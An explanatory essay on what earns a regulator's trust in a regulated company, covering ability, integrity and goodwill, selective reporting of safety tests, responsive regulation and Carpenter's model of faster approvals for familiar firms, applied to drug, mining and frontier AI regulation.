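# Technical Expertise and Relationships in How Regulators Come to Trust AI Developers

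## What it means for a regulator to trust a company

A regulator is a government body that makes or enforces rules for an industry, such as a drug agency, a bank supervisor or a mines inspectorate. Much of its work is deciding whether to accept, check or reject a company's claim that its product is safe. The company nearly always knows more than the official making that decision. Its staff designed the product and chose and ran the tests, while the official reads a file that the company wrote and has other files waiting.

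No agency has enough staff to check everything, and when a technology is new, almost no one outside the industry may be able to. So officials accept some claims without checking them. Regulators of medicines, mines and banks have long had to decide which claims to accept, and from whom. Governments now face the same question with frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

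People disagree about whether regulators should trust companies at all. Six and Verhoest (2017), in *Trust in regulatory regimes*, call trust a contested idea, especially between a regulator and the companies it regulates. According to the outline of a panel at the European Consortium for Political Research (ECPR), some argue that citizens will trust inspectors only if the inspectors distrust companies. But research on inspections has found that companies comply more when they believe the inspectors trust them.

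### Trust, reliance and verification

Regulatory trust is a regulator's willingness to rely on a company's claims or conduct without checking everything itself. It is a special case of the trust that *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines for organizations in general: a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, expecting them to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor them. Vulnerability is central to this definition because trust is needed only when someone has something to lose. An official who accepts a false claim about a drug, for example, exposes patients to harm and the agency to blame.

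Reliance is the act of signing an approval or skipping an inspection on the strength of what the company said. It can occur without trust. Mayer and colleagues note that people cooperate with those they do not trust when an outside power would punish deceit, when nothing important is at stake, or when the two sides' interests happen to match. An official who accepts laboratory records because falsifying them is a crime is depending on the criminal law. Another official may accept the same records because nobody at the agency can interpret them. Both decisions look like trust from outside, which makes it difficult for any study to infer trust from approvals.

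Predictability is also different from trust. A company that always presents its results in the best light is predictable, and an experienced official can work with it by discounting what it says. Mayer and colleagues make the same point with the example of a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. His staff can predict his reaction, so they keep quiet.

Verification is checking a claim by means the company does not control. An audit that a company designs and runs is evidence, sometimes good evidence, but it does not verify the company's claims. *Regulation and the Role of Trust* (Gunningham and Sinclair, 2009) examined mine inspectors in New South Wales, Australia, drawing on 151 interviews at mine sites and others with corporate managers, inspectors and union officials. Some inspectors said they quite often found basic breaches at mines that had just passed a company audit. Some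 government inspections don't verify a company's claims either. Gunningham found in the 1980s that the same inspectorate routinely warned the managers of an asbestos mine at Baryulgil before it visited, which gave them time to clean up and disguise the worst breaches, so the inspections verified very little.

A disaster in the same state illustrates the danger of unchecked reliance, though in this case companies relied on the government. In 1996 four miners at the Gretley colliery broke through into old, flooded workings and drowned. The operating companies argued in court that they were entitled to rely on plans of the old workings that a government department had supplied. The judge held that they should have done their own research to confirm that the plans were accurate.

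Researchers on regulation increasingly doubt that trust and verification are opposites. *Trust in regulatory relations* presents a model in which a regulator's trust and its controls can reinforce each other in getting companies to comply. *Trust and distrust in public governance settings* (Verhoest, Latusek and colleagues, 2024) surveyed people who deal professionally with finance, food safety and data protection regulators in nine European countries, and found that high trust and high distrust can coexist. The respondents were judging the agencies, so the result applies to an agency's view of a company only by analogy, though the analogy is a natural one. For example, an official may trust a bank's accounts and still watch its lending closely.

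### Ability, integrity and goodwill

Mayer and colleagues reviewed more than twenty earlier accounts of why one person trusts another and reduced the causes to three qualities that the trusting party perceives in the other. Ability is skill in a particular domain. Integrity means keeping to principles that the trusting party finds acceptable, so a firm that puts profit above everything else would not normally qualify, however consistently it did so. Goodwill, which they call benevolence, means wanting to do the trusting party good for reasons beyond one's own gain. The 1995 paper is theoretical, but Verhoest and colleagues report that empirical research now supports the idea that trust rests largely, though not entirely, on these qualities.

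Mayer and colleagues explain why each of them matters using the example of an employee looking for a mentor. A senior colleague who knows the profession and the company is able to help but may not do so. An honest colleague who lacks that knowledge cannot help much. A colleague who is both able and honest may still feel no particular attachment to the employee, who would then hesitate to tell her about a mistake.

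The limits of technical expertise are clearer when a regulator, rather than an employee, is deciding whether to trust a company. Technical expertise is the ability to produce and explain evidence about a product, and a company that has it can persuade by the substance of its case. When a drug company explains why its trial measured the right outcome, or an AI developer explains why its test would have caught a dangerous capability, officials learn that competent people understand the product. They learn much less about whether the company ran four other tests and left them out, and skillful presentation can make the omission harder to spot. A good technical argument is therefore mainly evidence of ability. It can also be evidence of integrity when a company volunteers results that damage its own case, and officials may reasonably give it credit for doing so.

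Ability is also specific to particular tasks. Mayer and colleagues give the example of someone whom colleagues trust with technical analysis but might not send to an important customer. Similarly, a company that excels at training AI models may be careless about securing them, so an official who is impressed by its training work has learned little about its security.

Repeated dealings can reveal integrity because they let officials compare what a company said with what happened. Officials can check whether side effects occurred at the rate the company predicted, and whether the company reported a fault itself or a hospital found it. Mayer and colleagues say people judge integrity partly by consistent past conduct, a match between words and deeds, and credible reports from others. Such reports matter for newcomers, because a company that has never dealt with an agency may have dealt with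 a foreign regulator, or with customers who will talk. Mayer and colleagues expected integrity to matter most at the start of a relationship, when people can learn about it second-hand, and goodwill to matter more as the parties get to know each other.

Goodwill is an awkward reason for a regulator to trust a company, because an official who trusts the wrong drug company mostly puts other people at risk, whereas an employee who trusts the wrong mentor suffers personally. A company can be sincerely considerate towards officials and still sell a bad product. Mayer and colleagues discuss a manager of doubtful integrity who looks after one employee at the expense of others, and they leave open whether that employee will trust him. A regulator favoured in this way has a stronger reason to withhold trust, because the others are the public it works for.

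### Track record, formal contact and personal ties

A good relationship between a company and its regulator can mean quite different things, and the evidence about each differs.

A track record is what a regulator has learned about a company from its earlier products and conduct. A food inspector who has found a restaurant's kitchen clean on five unannounced visits has a reason to inspect other restaurants first. A track record can also count against a company. The New South Wales inspectors who had compared company audits with the mines no longer trusted the audits much.

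Formal contact means recorded meetings and written advice under a set procedure. A homeowner who sends drawings to the planning office before building, and gets back a letter listing what to change, has had formal contact because the advice is in writing. Mining companies in New South Wales complained to Gunningham and Sinclair that the government department had informally promised to approve certain diesel equipment and then broken the promise, and that regional inspectors had put things managers told them in private into official letters. A set procedure would not have made the two sides agree, but it would have left less room to argue about who had promised what.

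Personal ties are acquaintance, shared background or job prospects that link individual officials to a company. For example, a building inspector might have worked for the builder, still have lunch with him and be willing to go back. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, cite a US telecommunications commissioner whose vote was pivotal in a series of decisions favourable to the industry, and who left just over a year later to become a vice-president at a regulated company. They think improper influence is plausible in such a case but far from proved.

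When an official retires, a company's track record and the minutes of its meetings with the regulator stay in the files, where a successor can read them and disagree, but the official's personal ties to the company are lost. A large company usually has all three, since years of formal meetings produce both a record and some friendships. A finding that well-connected companies do better with their regulator therefore does little to show which of the three is responsible.

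The worry is that closeness can lead to regulatory capture, which is industry influence that shifts regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated companies. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, the shift must be consistent or repeated, and the industry must intend it and act to bring it about, so an industry profiting from a rule does not by itself prove capture. Capture takes several forms and is often a matter of degree. It is hard to measure because someone first has to define the public interest. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that the statutes Congress has passed could be the standard.

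The New South Wales coal mines give reason to worry about distance between regulators and companies as well as closeness. In the seven years before the Gretley disaster, 33 people died in the state's coal mines without any prosecutions, and inspectors and companies were so close that some commentators spoke of capture. After the disaster, the state adopted a new enforcement policy and had won 33 prosecutions under it by August 2008. Trust collapsed, and managers and most of the inspectors interviewed said this was hindering safety because companies were withholding information they would once have shared. Many of these interviewees had a stake in the argument, and Gunningham and Sinclair had no credible statistics on whether the mines became safer or more dangerous.

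### Regulators with and without the power to refuse

How much a regulator needs to trust a company depends on what the regulator can do when it is in doubt. In the United States, for example, section 505 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (Social Security Administration, *P.L. 75–717*, 1938) bars anyone from putting a new drug into interstate commerce without an approved application. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is in doubt, it can refuse the application, and the company must come back with better evidence or give up.

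Much AI testing has no such backstop. An executive order of June 2026 asks US developers to give the government early access to their most advanced models, but it disclaims any mandatory licensing, in a clause reproduced in Ropes & Gray's law firm commentary, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Another legal commentary, on Mondaq, suggests that the consequences of staying out may still make taking part close to compulsory.

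An agency that depends on voluntary cooperation cannot insist on more evidence the way the FDA can. Its testers need the company's agreement before they can verify anything, so they have a reason to keep the company willing. When the FDA accepts a company's data, it does so with the power to refuse and prosecute, so part of what looks like trust is what Mayer and colleagues would call cooperation without trust. Testers who rely on voluntary cooperation have less legal backing, so they need more trust, and they have fewer ways to find out whether the company deserves it.

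### Three views of what should earn trust

There are three main views on whether and why a regulator should trust a company. One is that trust should rest on evidence and argument, so a company with a strong technical case should do equally well whether or not the agency has dealt with it before. Another is that trust should rest on long acquaintance, because documents cannot show how a company behaves when something goes wrong. Sceptics argue that regulators should not depend on trust and should put their effort into verification and legal powers instead.

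This disagreement is partly about values, but a good part of it is about facts. Drug companies that deal often with an agency may get faster approvals because officials favour them, or because officials already know them and need less time to decide. Meetings with the regulator may help a company whose evidence is weak. If they do, it matters whether the company used the advice to improve its evidence or only became better liked. Close ties may weaken oversight, as the sceptics fear, but so might a company's expertise, if the examiners know too little to challenge it. With AI, a prior question is whether anyone outside the company can check its evidence of safety. If nobody can, a developer's technical case still shows that its staff are clever, but officials need some other reason to believe them.

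## The view that evidence and argument earn trust

Officials can hand a test report to a colleague who has never met anyone from the company, defend it in court, and go back to it if the product fails. They cannot do this with a good impression of the company's managers. A start-up making its first application can also submit a report as good as an established firm's. The decision then depends on the product, which is what will hurt people if something is wrong. People who hold this view therefore think regulators should rely on evidence and argument, and on little else.

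The view that evidence and argument earn trust depends partly on economic theory about when it makes sense to believe an interested party. Whether officials really work this way is a separate question, and some of the most useful evidence on it comes from American rule-making.

### Claims anyone can make and claims officials can check

Suppose half of all products of some kind are safe, and a company knows whether its product is safe but the regulator does not. The company says its product is safe. It would have said so either way, because approval is worth a lot to it and it loses nothing by making the claim. The regulator has learned nothing and should still put the chance that the product is safe at 50%.

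Economists call such statements cheap talk. In the standard model, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, one party has information that the other needs to make a decision. The informed party faces no direct penalty for what it says, and the other can't verify it. The closer their interests, the more detail the informed party can credibly convey, so officials might believe a company that would lose as much as the public from a bad product. Once their interests differ enough, the messages convey nothing.

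In separate papers published in 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied what happens when an informed party can withhold information but cannot lie. A seller may decline to show a test result, but the buyer can verify any result it does show. Under those conditions, the buyer can infer that a withheld result is unfavorable.

Suppose a drug injures the livers of one, two, three, four or five patients in every thousand. The company knows the true figure, but the official considers each equally likely. If the company publishes nothing, the official might start by assuming the average, which is three. A company whose figure is one or two would do better by publishing it. That leaves only companies with a three, four or five silent, and their average is four, so a company with a three publishes as well. A company with a four then does the same, because the official would otherwise assume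 a figure worse than four. Only a company with a five has nothing to gain by publishing, so the official can take silence to mean five.

The argument needs several conditions to hold at once. Publishing must be easy, publishing false figures must be risky, and the official must be sceptical enough to draw the inference. She must also know that the company has the figure, and this condition can easily fail. A company that never measured liver injury has an innocent reason for saying nothing, and a company that did measure it can pretend it didn't. An agency can largely solve this problem by asking the company directly whether it ran the measurement, with a legal penalty for a false answer.

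### What a reported pass is worth

The regulator might then use a test that 90% of safe products and 20% of unsafe ones pass. If 100 of 200 products are safe, 90 safe ones and 20 unsafe ones will pass. So 90 of the 110 products that pass are safe. Although the test is far from perfect, a pass raises the regulator's confidence that a product is safe from 50% to about 82%, whichever company made it.

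Suppose instead that the company runs three independent tests of this kind and reports only one that the product passed. A safe product will almost certainly pass at least one of the three. An unsafe product will fail all three about 51% of the time, so about 49% of unsafe products will also arrive with a genuine pass. The regulator then sees roughly 100 safe products and 49 unsafe ones, so the chance that any one of them is safe falls to about 67%. If the company ran ten tests and picked a pass, the chance would be 53%, hardly better than if the regulator had only the company's word.

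| What the official has been shown | Chance that the product is safe |
|---|---|
| The company's word | 50% |
| The result of the only test, a pass | 82% |
| One pass, picked from three tests | 67% |
| One pass, picked from ten tests | 53% |
| All three results: three passes | 99% |
| All three results: two passes and a fail | 72% |
| All three results: one pass and two fails | 7% |

The company does not lie in any of these cases. But if an official mistakes a pass that the company picked from several tests for the result of a single test, she will think that 18% of such products are unsafe, when the true share is 33%. Some of the products she approves will have two failures she never saw, as in the last row.

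Selective reporting also hurts companies that don't do it. A company that ran one test and passed it deserves the 82%, but it may be unable to prove that it ran only one. If other companies' selective reporting leads the official to think it equally likely that this company ran one test or three, she should put the chance of safety at about 73%.

It can win them back by registering its tests. Before testing, it files a list of the tests it will run and the result needed to pass each one, and afterwards it reports every result. The official can then count the results. Registration also supplies the condition that Grossman and Milgrom's argument lacked, because she knows which results exist and can treat a missing one as bad news.

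A weak test is still weak evidence when it is registered. If unsafe products passed 80% of the time instead of 20%, a registered and fully reported pass would justify only 53% confidence that the product is safe. Someone still has to judge how often unsafe products would pass, and a company that chooses its own tests has an incentive to underestimate that rate. Real tests are also not fully independent, and three tests that share a flaw provide less evidence than three independent ones, even when all the results are reported.

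Regulators who review published science may reject a study because of what it leaves out. When they assess a chemical, they often collect every study on it and discard those that fail set criteria. In *How can academic researchers more effectively contribute to environmental toxicology and health*, environmental health researchers report that such reviews often keep only about 5% of the papers they start with. One review of diisobutyl phthalate kept 19 of 1,184. Reviewers frequently exclude a paper because it doesn't say that samples were assigned to groups at random and scored blind. Most toxicologists do both routinely, so they don't think to mention it. The researchers advise their colleagues to state these steps, file protocols publicly in advance, and report negative findings along with the rest.

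Companies also need a reason to run tests that might go against them. In *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009) modelled how a regulator's power to refuse approval gives companies that reason. Neither side in their model knows a product's quality for certain, though the company has the better estimate. The company can pay for up to two experiments, whose results the regulator sees, and then submit the product or withdraw it.

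For example, a stronger product might have a record equivalent to four successes in ten trials and a weaker one three in ten, while the regulator wants an expected success rate of 41%. Neither product meets that standard yet. One success in a new experiment takes the stronger product to five in eleven, or 45%, but the weaker one needs two successes in a row to reach five in twelve, just under 42%. Both companies have a reason to experiment, and the regulator learns something from the results about which product it is looking at.

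Carpenter and colleagues conclude that a company will produce more information under such a veto than without one, even if it and the regulator disagree only about how good a product must be to win approval. An agency without a veto, such as one that tests AI models by agreement, can't create this incentive in the same way. The model includes only one company and omits many of the costs of an approval system. It also assumes that every result is observable, so the problem of hidden tests can't arise.

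### What persuades officials who write rules

American rule-making is a good place to see whether officials respond to evidence and argument, because much of it happens in public and in writing. An agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments from anyone, and must consider them before it issues the final version. Courts can overturn a rule if the agency disregarded the comments. Comments usually concern what a rule should require, not whether one company's product is safe. Still, a company that comments on a rule is trying to get officials to accept its claims, much as it does when it applies for an approval.

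Officials say they want substance. In its guidance on writing comments, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tells commenters to rely on sound reasoning and scientific evidence, and to provide data. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 115 former EPA regulators surveyed by Topazian, McGinty and Hearne (2024) valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. Former officials know the work from the inside and no longer have an agency to protect. But few people would tell a researcher that anything other than substance had swayed them, so the survey is better evidence of what regulators think they should value than of what influenced them.

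Alexander Love (2026) examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and checked whether the binding text had changed where an agency cited a comment. In about two thirds of citations, it had not. Agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject, particularly comments from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record that will stand up in court, while keeping the policy they wanted.

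This is a problem for the view that substance persuades, but it doesn't refute it. An official who reads a good argument and rejects it for a better one is still responding to substance. But a citation looks the same whether she weighed the argument or added the reference only for a judge to see. The other third of citations is also ambiguous, because the agency may have been planning the change anyway.

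Other counts suggest that agencies agree to small changes more readily than large ones. The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* reports that, in rules with large economic effects, agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. Requests to clarify the wording succeeded more than half the time, and requests to change the policy significantly less often. Agencies answered legal objections at the greatest length but rarely changed anything because of them, which fits Love's explanation well.

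*Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) compared more than 12,000 individual obligations, such as deadlines and emissions thresholds, in proposed EPA rules with the final versions. The EPA revised 69% of obligations that five or more commenters had addressed and 52% of the rest, but within any one rule-making the gap was smaller and could have been chance. Obligations that drew opposition fared much like those that drew support, so officials do not seem to have been tallying comments for and against. Most of the revisions were to obligations that no commenter had mentioned, so public comments on those points cannot explain them.

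*Why Comment?* (Kinnard, 2026), a working paper, offers the most direct comparison of substance with power. It examines 255 comments that members of Congress sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, on 63 rules, and counts how often the final rules cited them. Members of Congress can call hearings and cut budgets, so an agency has an obvious reason to humour the powerful ones. Doubling a comment's number of pages was associated with a chance of citation about 12 percentage points higher. Signatures from the chairs of the committees that oversee the agency made no detectable difference, nor did membership of the majority party.

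Kinnard reads this as evidence that the agency responds to information. It offers some support, but page count is a crude measure of quality, and the number of footnotes, which should be a better one, had no predictive value. The estimates for committee chairs are also too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. Love's results show that citation does not imply agreement. Kinnard also notes that earlier research on other requests from legislators found that agencies favoured powerful members.

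The number of comments, by contrast, seems to matter little. Balla and colleagues found that mass comment campaigns generally did not influence the EPA. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* and *Why Comment?* both cite research finding that businesses and wealthy organizations have more influence than others over final rules. Costa, Desmarais and Hird, in *Public Comments’ Influence on Science Use in U.S. Rulemaking*, also found signs that some types of commenter had more effect than others on the science that the EPA used. These findings don't settle whether the influence comes from money or evidence, because a company that can pay toxicologists and economists will submit a comment with better evidence.

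There are also exceptions where the number of comments seems to matter. When Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, was deciding in 2022 on coverage of an Alzheimer's treatment, it received more than 1,000 comments from self-identified relatives or caregivers of someone with Down syndrome. *A review of public comments* recounts that the agency dropped its proposal to exclude people with Down syndrome. The commenters knew the patients, so their comments may have influenced the agency as much through the information they gave as through their number.

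If substance does persuade, companies should supply a lot of it. Tran and colleagues tested whether they do so on AI. They collected 40 federal dockets on AI (a docket is the public file on a proposed rule or a request for information) from ten agencies, and kept 2,664 comments after discarding very short ones and copies from mass campaigns. They used language models to extract every source the comments cited, classified the sources by type, and compared commenters, controlling for comment length.

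Businesses supplied less evidence than any other kind of organization. At equal length, comments from governments, universities, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments did. Businesses mostly cited websites, and universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Tran and colleagues take this as a sign that comments alone are not a route to information capture, in which an industry controls regulators by controlling what they read. They also note that companies calling for evidence-based policy supplied rather little evidence in their comments.

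The second point is fair, but the method probably undercounts the evidence companies supplied. Tran and colleagues left out attachments such as appended reports, and a company that described its own unpublished data without citing anything would score zero. Some of the websites may have held serious technical reports. Companies may also leave documented arguments to their trade associations, which cited legal sources at more than three times the rate that businesses did.

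Most importantly, Tran and colleagues measured the evidence that commenters supplied, not its influence. Many of the dockets haven't led to a rule, so the comments often can't be compared with an outcome. The study can't show whether officials gave more weight to well-documented submissions or whether citing few sources hurt the companies. Companies also have other ways to reach officials, including lobbying and testimony to Congress.

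### When an official cannot judge the argument

All of this assumes that the official can follow the evidence, and often she can't. Two analysts may give her opposite conclusions from the same data. Both are fluent and use equations, and she can't find the mistake in either argument. So she asks which of them has the better reputation, who is paying them, and whether this company has misled the agency before. On this objection, everyone but the experts has to judge the person making an argument, because only experts can judge the argument itself.

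The objection holds for much regulatory work, but an official may be able to check the points on which an argument depends without the expertise needed to follow all of it. With a registered test, she needs to see whether the company ran the tests it listed, whether each one has a result, and whether the results clear the threshold the company named beforehand. She can do that without understanding the chemistry. She can ask specialists the hard question of how often an unsafe product would pass, and ask it once for a whole class of products.

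Opponents also do some of an official's checking. In rule-making, the public file contains both an industry's cost estimate and its critics' objections, and an official who could have written neither can still notice when one side has no answer. This works only when the critics have the data, so it does little for a confidential application.

Agencies can also draw on outside expertise. The FDA asks advisory committees of outside specialists about some new drugs. The 2026 review *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* reports that several studies have found the agency's decisions closely follow the committees' votes. The committees and the agency may simply have read the same evidence the same way. Only one study in the review tried to estimate the committees' influence, and it found that a larger share of votes in favour made approval more likely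 and faster. But the share of newly approved drugs that went to a committee fell from 59% in 2011 to 6% in 2021.

Choosing the specialists is itself a judgement about people, so a weaker form of the objection still holds. But an official can base this judgement on an adviser's qualifications and financial interests, which she can write down for others to dispute, rather than on a feeling that the company's people are sound.

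Judging people in this way also has critics. *Scientific and Legal Perspectives on Science Generated for Regulatory Activities* (2007) contains an argument against discounting research because a regulated company paid for it. It acknowledges a growing literature reporting that industry-funded studies favour their sponsors more often, but replies that government-funded scientists may face pressures of their own, and that funding may follow a scientist's existing views instead of shaping them. Both replies have some force, but the three-test example suggests a more practical answer. Who paid for a study matters most when nobody knows how many unreported studies the sponsor also ran. If the sponsor registered every study and reported every result, an official has much less reason to care who paid.

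None of these remedies helps much when hardly anyone outside the company can evaluate the test. The models that banks build to estimate their own risks can come close to this, as can some of AI developers' safety tests of their own systems. An official may then have a complete file, registered in advance, but no independent estimate of how often a dangerous product would pass. She still has to decide, and the company's past conduct may be the only part of its case that she can check.

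## The view that long acquaintance earns trust

People who think long acquaintance should earn trust argue that some of the most useful facts about a company come out only over years of dealing with it.

The most important thing an official learns from long acquaintance with a company is what it does when its results are bad. Two drug companies whose first products both did well in trials look equally honest, because neither had a bad result to hide. An official can tell them apart only later, if both drugs turn out to cause harm and only one company reports it promptly. She can then use this to judge the claims in their next applications that she can't check.

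Acquaintance also gives a company something to lose by deceiving officials. Suppose a company can save $2 million by hiding a bad result. If officials find out, they will stop taking its word, and the extra inspections and delays will cost it $500,000 on every later application. If they are certain to find out, hiding the result costs more than it saves for any company that expects to file more than four later applications. If they have only an even chance of finding out, it costs more on average only for a company that expects to file more than eight. The threat of these later costs doesn't deter a company that plans to file once and leave the market.

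The argument is weaker for a company whose survival depends on one product, because it may gain more from a single deception than it could lose in decades of later dealings. The threat of that loss also deters deception only if officials eventually discover the truth. An official who has never caught a company lying may be dealing with an honest company or with one that hides things well.

### Cooperating first and escalating later

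In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ayres and Braithwaite advise regulators managing a long relationship with a company to begin with persuasion, punish the company if it abuses this, and forgive it once it complies again. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* describes this as arguably the most influential recent model of how regulators enforce rules.

Ayres and Braithwaite build on a game that John Scholz used to model regulation in the 1980s. In each round, the company either complies with the rules or evades them, and the regulator either persuades or punishes. Each side does better in that round by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do worse when neither cooperates than when both do. If the two sides will meet only once, a company that cares only about money will cheat. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of someone who breaks customs rules in a foreign country.

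If a regulator and a company expect to keep meeting, the regulator can do better by playing tit-for-tat. She cooperates until the company cheats, punishes it when it does, and cooperates again as soon as it complies. The company can take advantage of her only once before she punishes it, and it always has a reason to return to compliance.

Braithwaite had interviewed managers and watched inspections in coal mines, drug companies and nursing homes, which convinced him that managers were not motivated only by money. Some nursing homes made expensive improvements even where inspectors never prosecuted anyone. Managers like these resent an inspector who treats them as suspects, and may stop making the effort. Other managers exploit an inspector who only persuades. An inspector often can't tell which sort of manager she is facing, and the same manager can behave differently from one month to the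 next, but with tit-for-tat she doesn't need to know in advance.

Regulators also need small penalties. An agency whose only sanction is to close a business can hardly use it for a minor offence, and companies know this. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore recommend an "enforcement pyramid". At its wide base, officials try persuasion. If that fails, they send a warning letter, then impose a fine, prosecute, suspend the company's licence and finally revoke it. The pyramid also deters companies from holding out for a settlement that would be cheaper than immediate compliance, since the penalties rise while they wait.

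In this method a company does not have to earn the regulator's cooperation, but it can lose it through its conduct. The method also relies on legal powers that do not depend on how long the regulator has known the company. Chester Bowles, who worked at the US price-control agency during the Second World War, thought that 20% of companies would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and 75% would obey as long as they believed the agency would punish the 5%. These were rough impressions, but they suggest why honest companies want a regulator to be hard on dishonest ones.

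Good relations also bring inspectors information. Ayres and Braithwaite report that inspectors who arrive as tough law enforcers learn little, while friendly ones hear things they can later use for tough enforcement. Braithwaite saw safety directors at coal mines take an inspector aside, explain that head office had refused to pay for a repair, and ask the inspector to insist on it. In American and Australian nursing homes, staff gave inspectors a useful tip-off on nearly every visit. Similarly, managers in New South Wales told Gunningham and Sinclair that companies stopped sharing safety information when prosecutions became common.

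Closeness encourages corruption as well as cooperation. A study of 96 Australian agencies by Peter Grabosky and Braithwaite found that agencies were more likely to avoid prosecution when they regulated few companies in a single industry, when the same inspectors kept visiting the same companies, and when many inspectors came from that industry. Tit-for-tat would produce this pattern, because cooperation needs repeated meetings, but so would capture. Someone offering bribes also prefers to deal with the same official every time, because the two can sound each other out slowly and each learn whether the other keeps a bargain. Police forces and regulators often rotate their staff to prevent corruption, but rotation also destroys the acquaintance that makes honest cooperation possible.

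Ayres and Braithwaite would keep the relationship but add a third party, such as a trade union in workplace safety or an environmental group in pollution control. The third party would see everything the regulator sees, sit in on negotiations, and could take the company to court itself. In *Responsive regulation*, an overview on his website, Braithwaite still holds that without such outsiders money will capture and corrupt regulation. So even leading advocates of cooperation between companies and regulators don't think the two should deal with each other without outside scrutiny.

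Most of the evidence in the 1992 book comes from Braithwaite's interviews and observations. These are good for showing how inspectors and managers behave, but they can't show that cooperative agencies prevent more harm than strict ones. The Australian study identified a group of agencies with enormous powers that they almost never used, such as the central bank, which could take over other banks. Ayres and Braithwaite call these agencies "benign big guns". But Grabosky and Braithwaite did not have the data to say whether these agencies achieved more than the others.

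### Why a regulator may need less time with a company it knows

Acquaintance might also save time, because an official who already knows a company has less to find out. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) models this idea mathematically. The agency in the model does no favours for any company, cares about its reputation for protecting the public, and feels pressure from patients who want new drugs. It still tends to approve products from familiar companies sooner.

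In the model, every product has a level of danger that the agency can't observe directly. Before the review, the agency knows only that danger averages m across products, with a variance of s. (Variance measures how widely values spread around their average.) During the review, the agency watches the harm to patients in trials add up, and after t units of review it has counted a total harm of x. This count is noisy, since some patients would have fallen ill anyway and some trials are lucky. The variance of the noise is σ² for each unit of review. The agency combines what it believed beforehand with what it has seen, using the standard formulas of Bayesian statistics:

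Estimated danger (the posterior mean) = (m/s + x/σ²) ÷ (1/s + t/σ²)

Remaining uncertainty (the posterior variance) = 1 ÷ (1/s + t/σ²)

The estimated danger is a weighted average of m, the figure for products in general, and x/t, the rate of harm in this product's trials. When the review begins, all the weight is on m. As the review goes on, the weight moves to x/t and the remaining uncertainty shrinks. Noisier trials slow both changes.

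Carpenter argues that a sensible agency would wait to approve a product until its estimated danger had fallen below the acceptable level by some margin, because it cannot fully undo an approval. Once a drug has hurt enough people to justify a recall, observers conclude that the agency should never have approved it, and the recall does not restore its reputation. If the agency waits, it can still change its mind when the next results arrive. The margin is wide when the agency is very uncertain, because new results could easily change its view, and narrow when it is nearly sure. Even an agency with no special dislike of risk would require this margin.

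Carpenter then assumes that some companies tend to make more dangerous products than others. Each product's danger has one part of its own and another that it shares with the company's other products. The agency learns about the shared part from each product it reviews. The variance of that part is 1 for a company the agency has never dealt with, and 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, after four approved products. The agency therefore begins the company's next review with less uncertainty and needs a narrower margin, so on average it approves the product sooner.

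A simplified example shows roughly how large the effect is. Suppose the agency approves a product once its remaining uncertainty has fallen to 0.5. (In Carpenter's model, the approval threshold moves during the review, and the agency compares it with the estimated danger.) Let the variance of the product's own part be 1 and that of the noise be 4. A newcomer starts with a total variance of 1 + 1 = 2. For the remaining uncertainty to reach 0.5, the denominator of the second formula must reach 2. It starts at 1/2 and each unit of review adds 1/4, so the review takes 6 units. The company with four approved products starts with a total variance of 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. Its denominator starts at 1/1.2, or about 0.83, and reaches 2 after about 4.7 units.

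| Products the agency has already approved | Starting variance | Units of review needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 4.7 |
| 9 | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| Unlimited | 1.0 | 4.0 |

The first approved product shortens the review by as much as the next three combined. The review never takes less than 4 units of time, because even a company the agency knows perfectly can make an unusual product.

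### When the familiar company has a poor record

An agency may know a company well because the company's products keep hurting people. Carpenter found that such a company can still win approval before an unknown one with identical trial results if its record is only somewhat poor. The poor record raises the agency's initial estimate of the danger, but the agency also requires a narrower margin because it knows the company, and in these cases the narrower margin matters more.

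The same variances illustrate this under a different approval rule. Suppose products have an average danger of 5, the acceptable level is 6, and the margin is the square of the remaining uncertainty, the form Carpenter uses in his proof. In the trials of both products, harm occurs at exactly the average rate of 5.

The agency's estimate for the newcomer's product stays at 5, so the agency approves it when the margin has shrunk to 1, after 2 units of review. Suppose the products of the company with four approvals have been more dangerous than average by 0.4. The agency's estimate for its new product starts at 5.4, but approval takes only about 1.4 units. If the company's products had been more dangerous by 1, approval would take about 2.7 units, longer than for the newcomer. If the difference were 0.7, the two companies would wait equally long. Carpenter adds that a company with a bad record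 is likely to be approved sooner than a newcomer only if the agency can approve its product fairly early, because the benefit of familiarity fades faster than the effect of the bad record as the review goes on.

The agency knows the company's products are slightly worse than average and allows for that, so it isn't being careless. But its attitude is closer to the predictability that Mayer and colleagues distinguish from trust. It relies on the company because it knows roughly what to expect, not because of the company's integrity.

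Integrity plays no role in Carpenter's model, because the agency sees every harm that occurs in the trials. A real company that hid injuries for years would have a better record than it deserved, and an agency following the model would approve its next product too soon. The model therefore supports only part of the case for long acquaintance, that experience with a company's products can reasonably replace some review. It doesn't show that this experience reveals whether the company is honest.

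It also shows how a neutral agency can disadvantage newcomers. In the example with the fixed target, the newcomer waits longer even if its product is as safe as its rival's. Carpenter points out that an established company can absorb a delay that might cripple a start-up. Large companies could win faster approvals even from an agency that no company had influenced, though critics who see this pattern often suspect capture. To tell the two explanations apart, he suggests comparing companies with the same number of earlier applications. If familiarity is the cause, the advantage of large companies should shrink or disappear in that comparison. Several studies of drug approvals have looked for effects of this kind.

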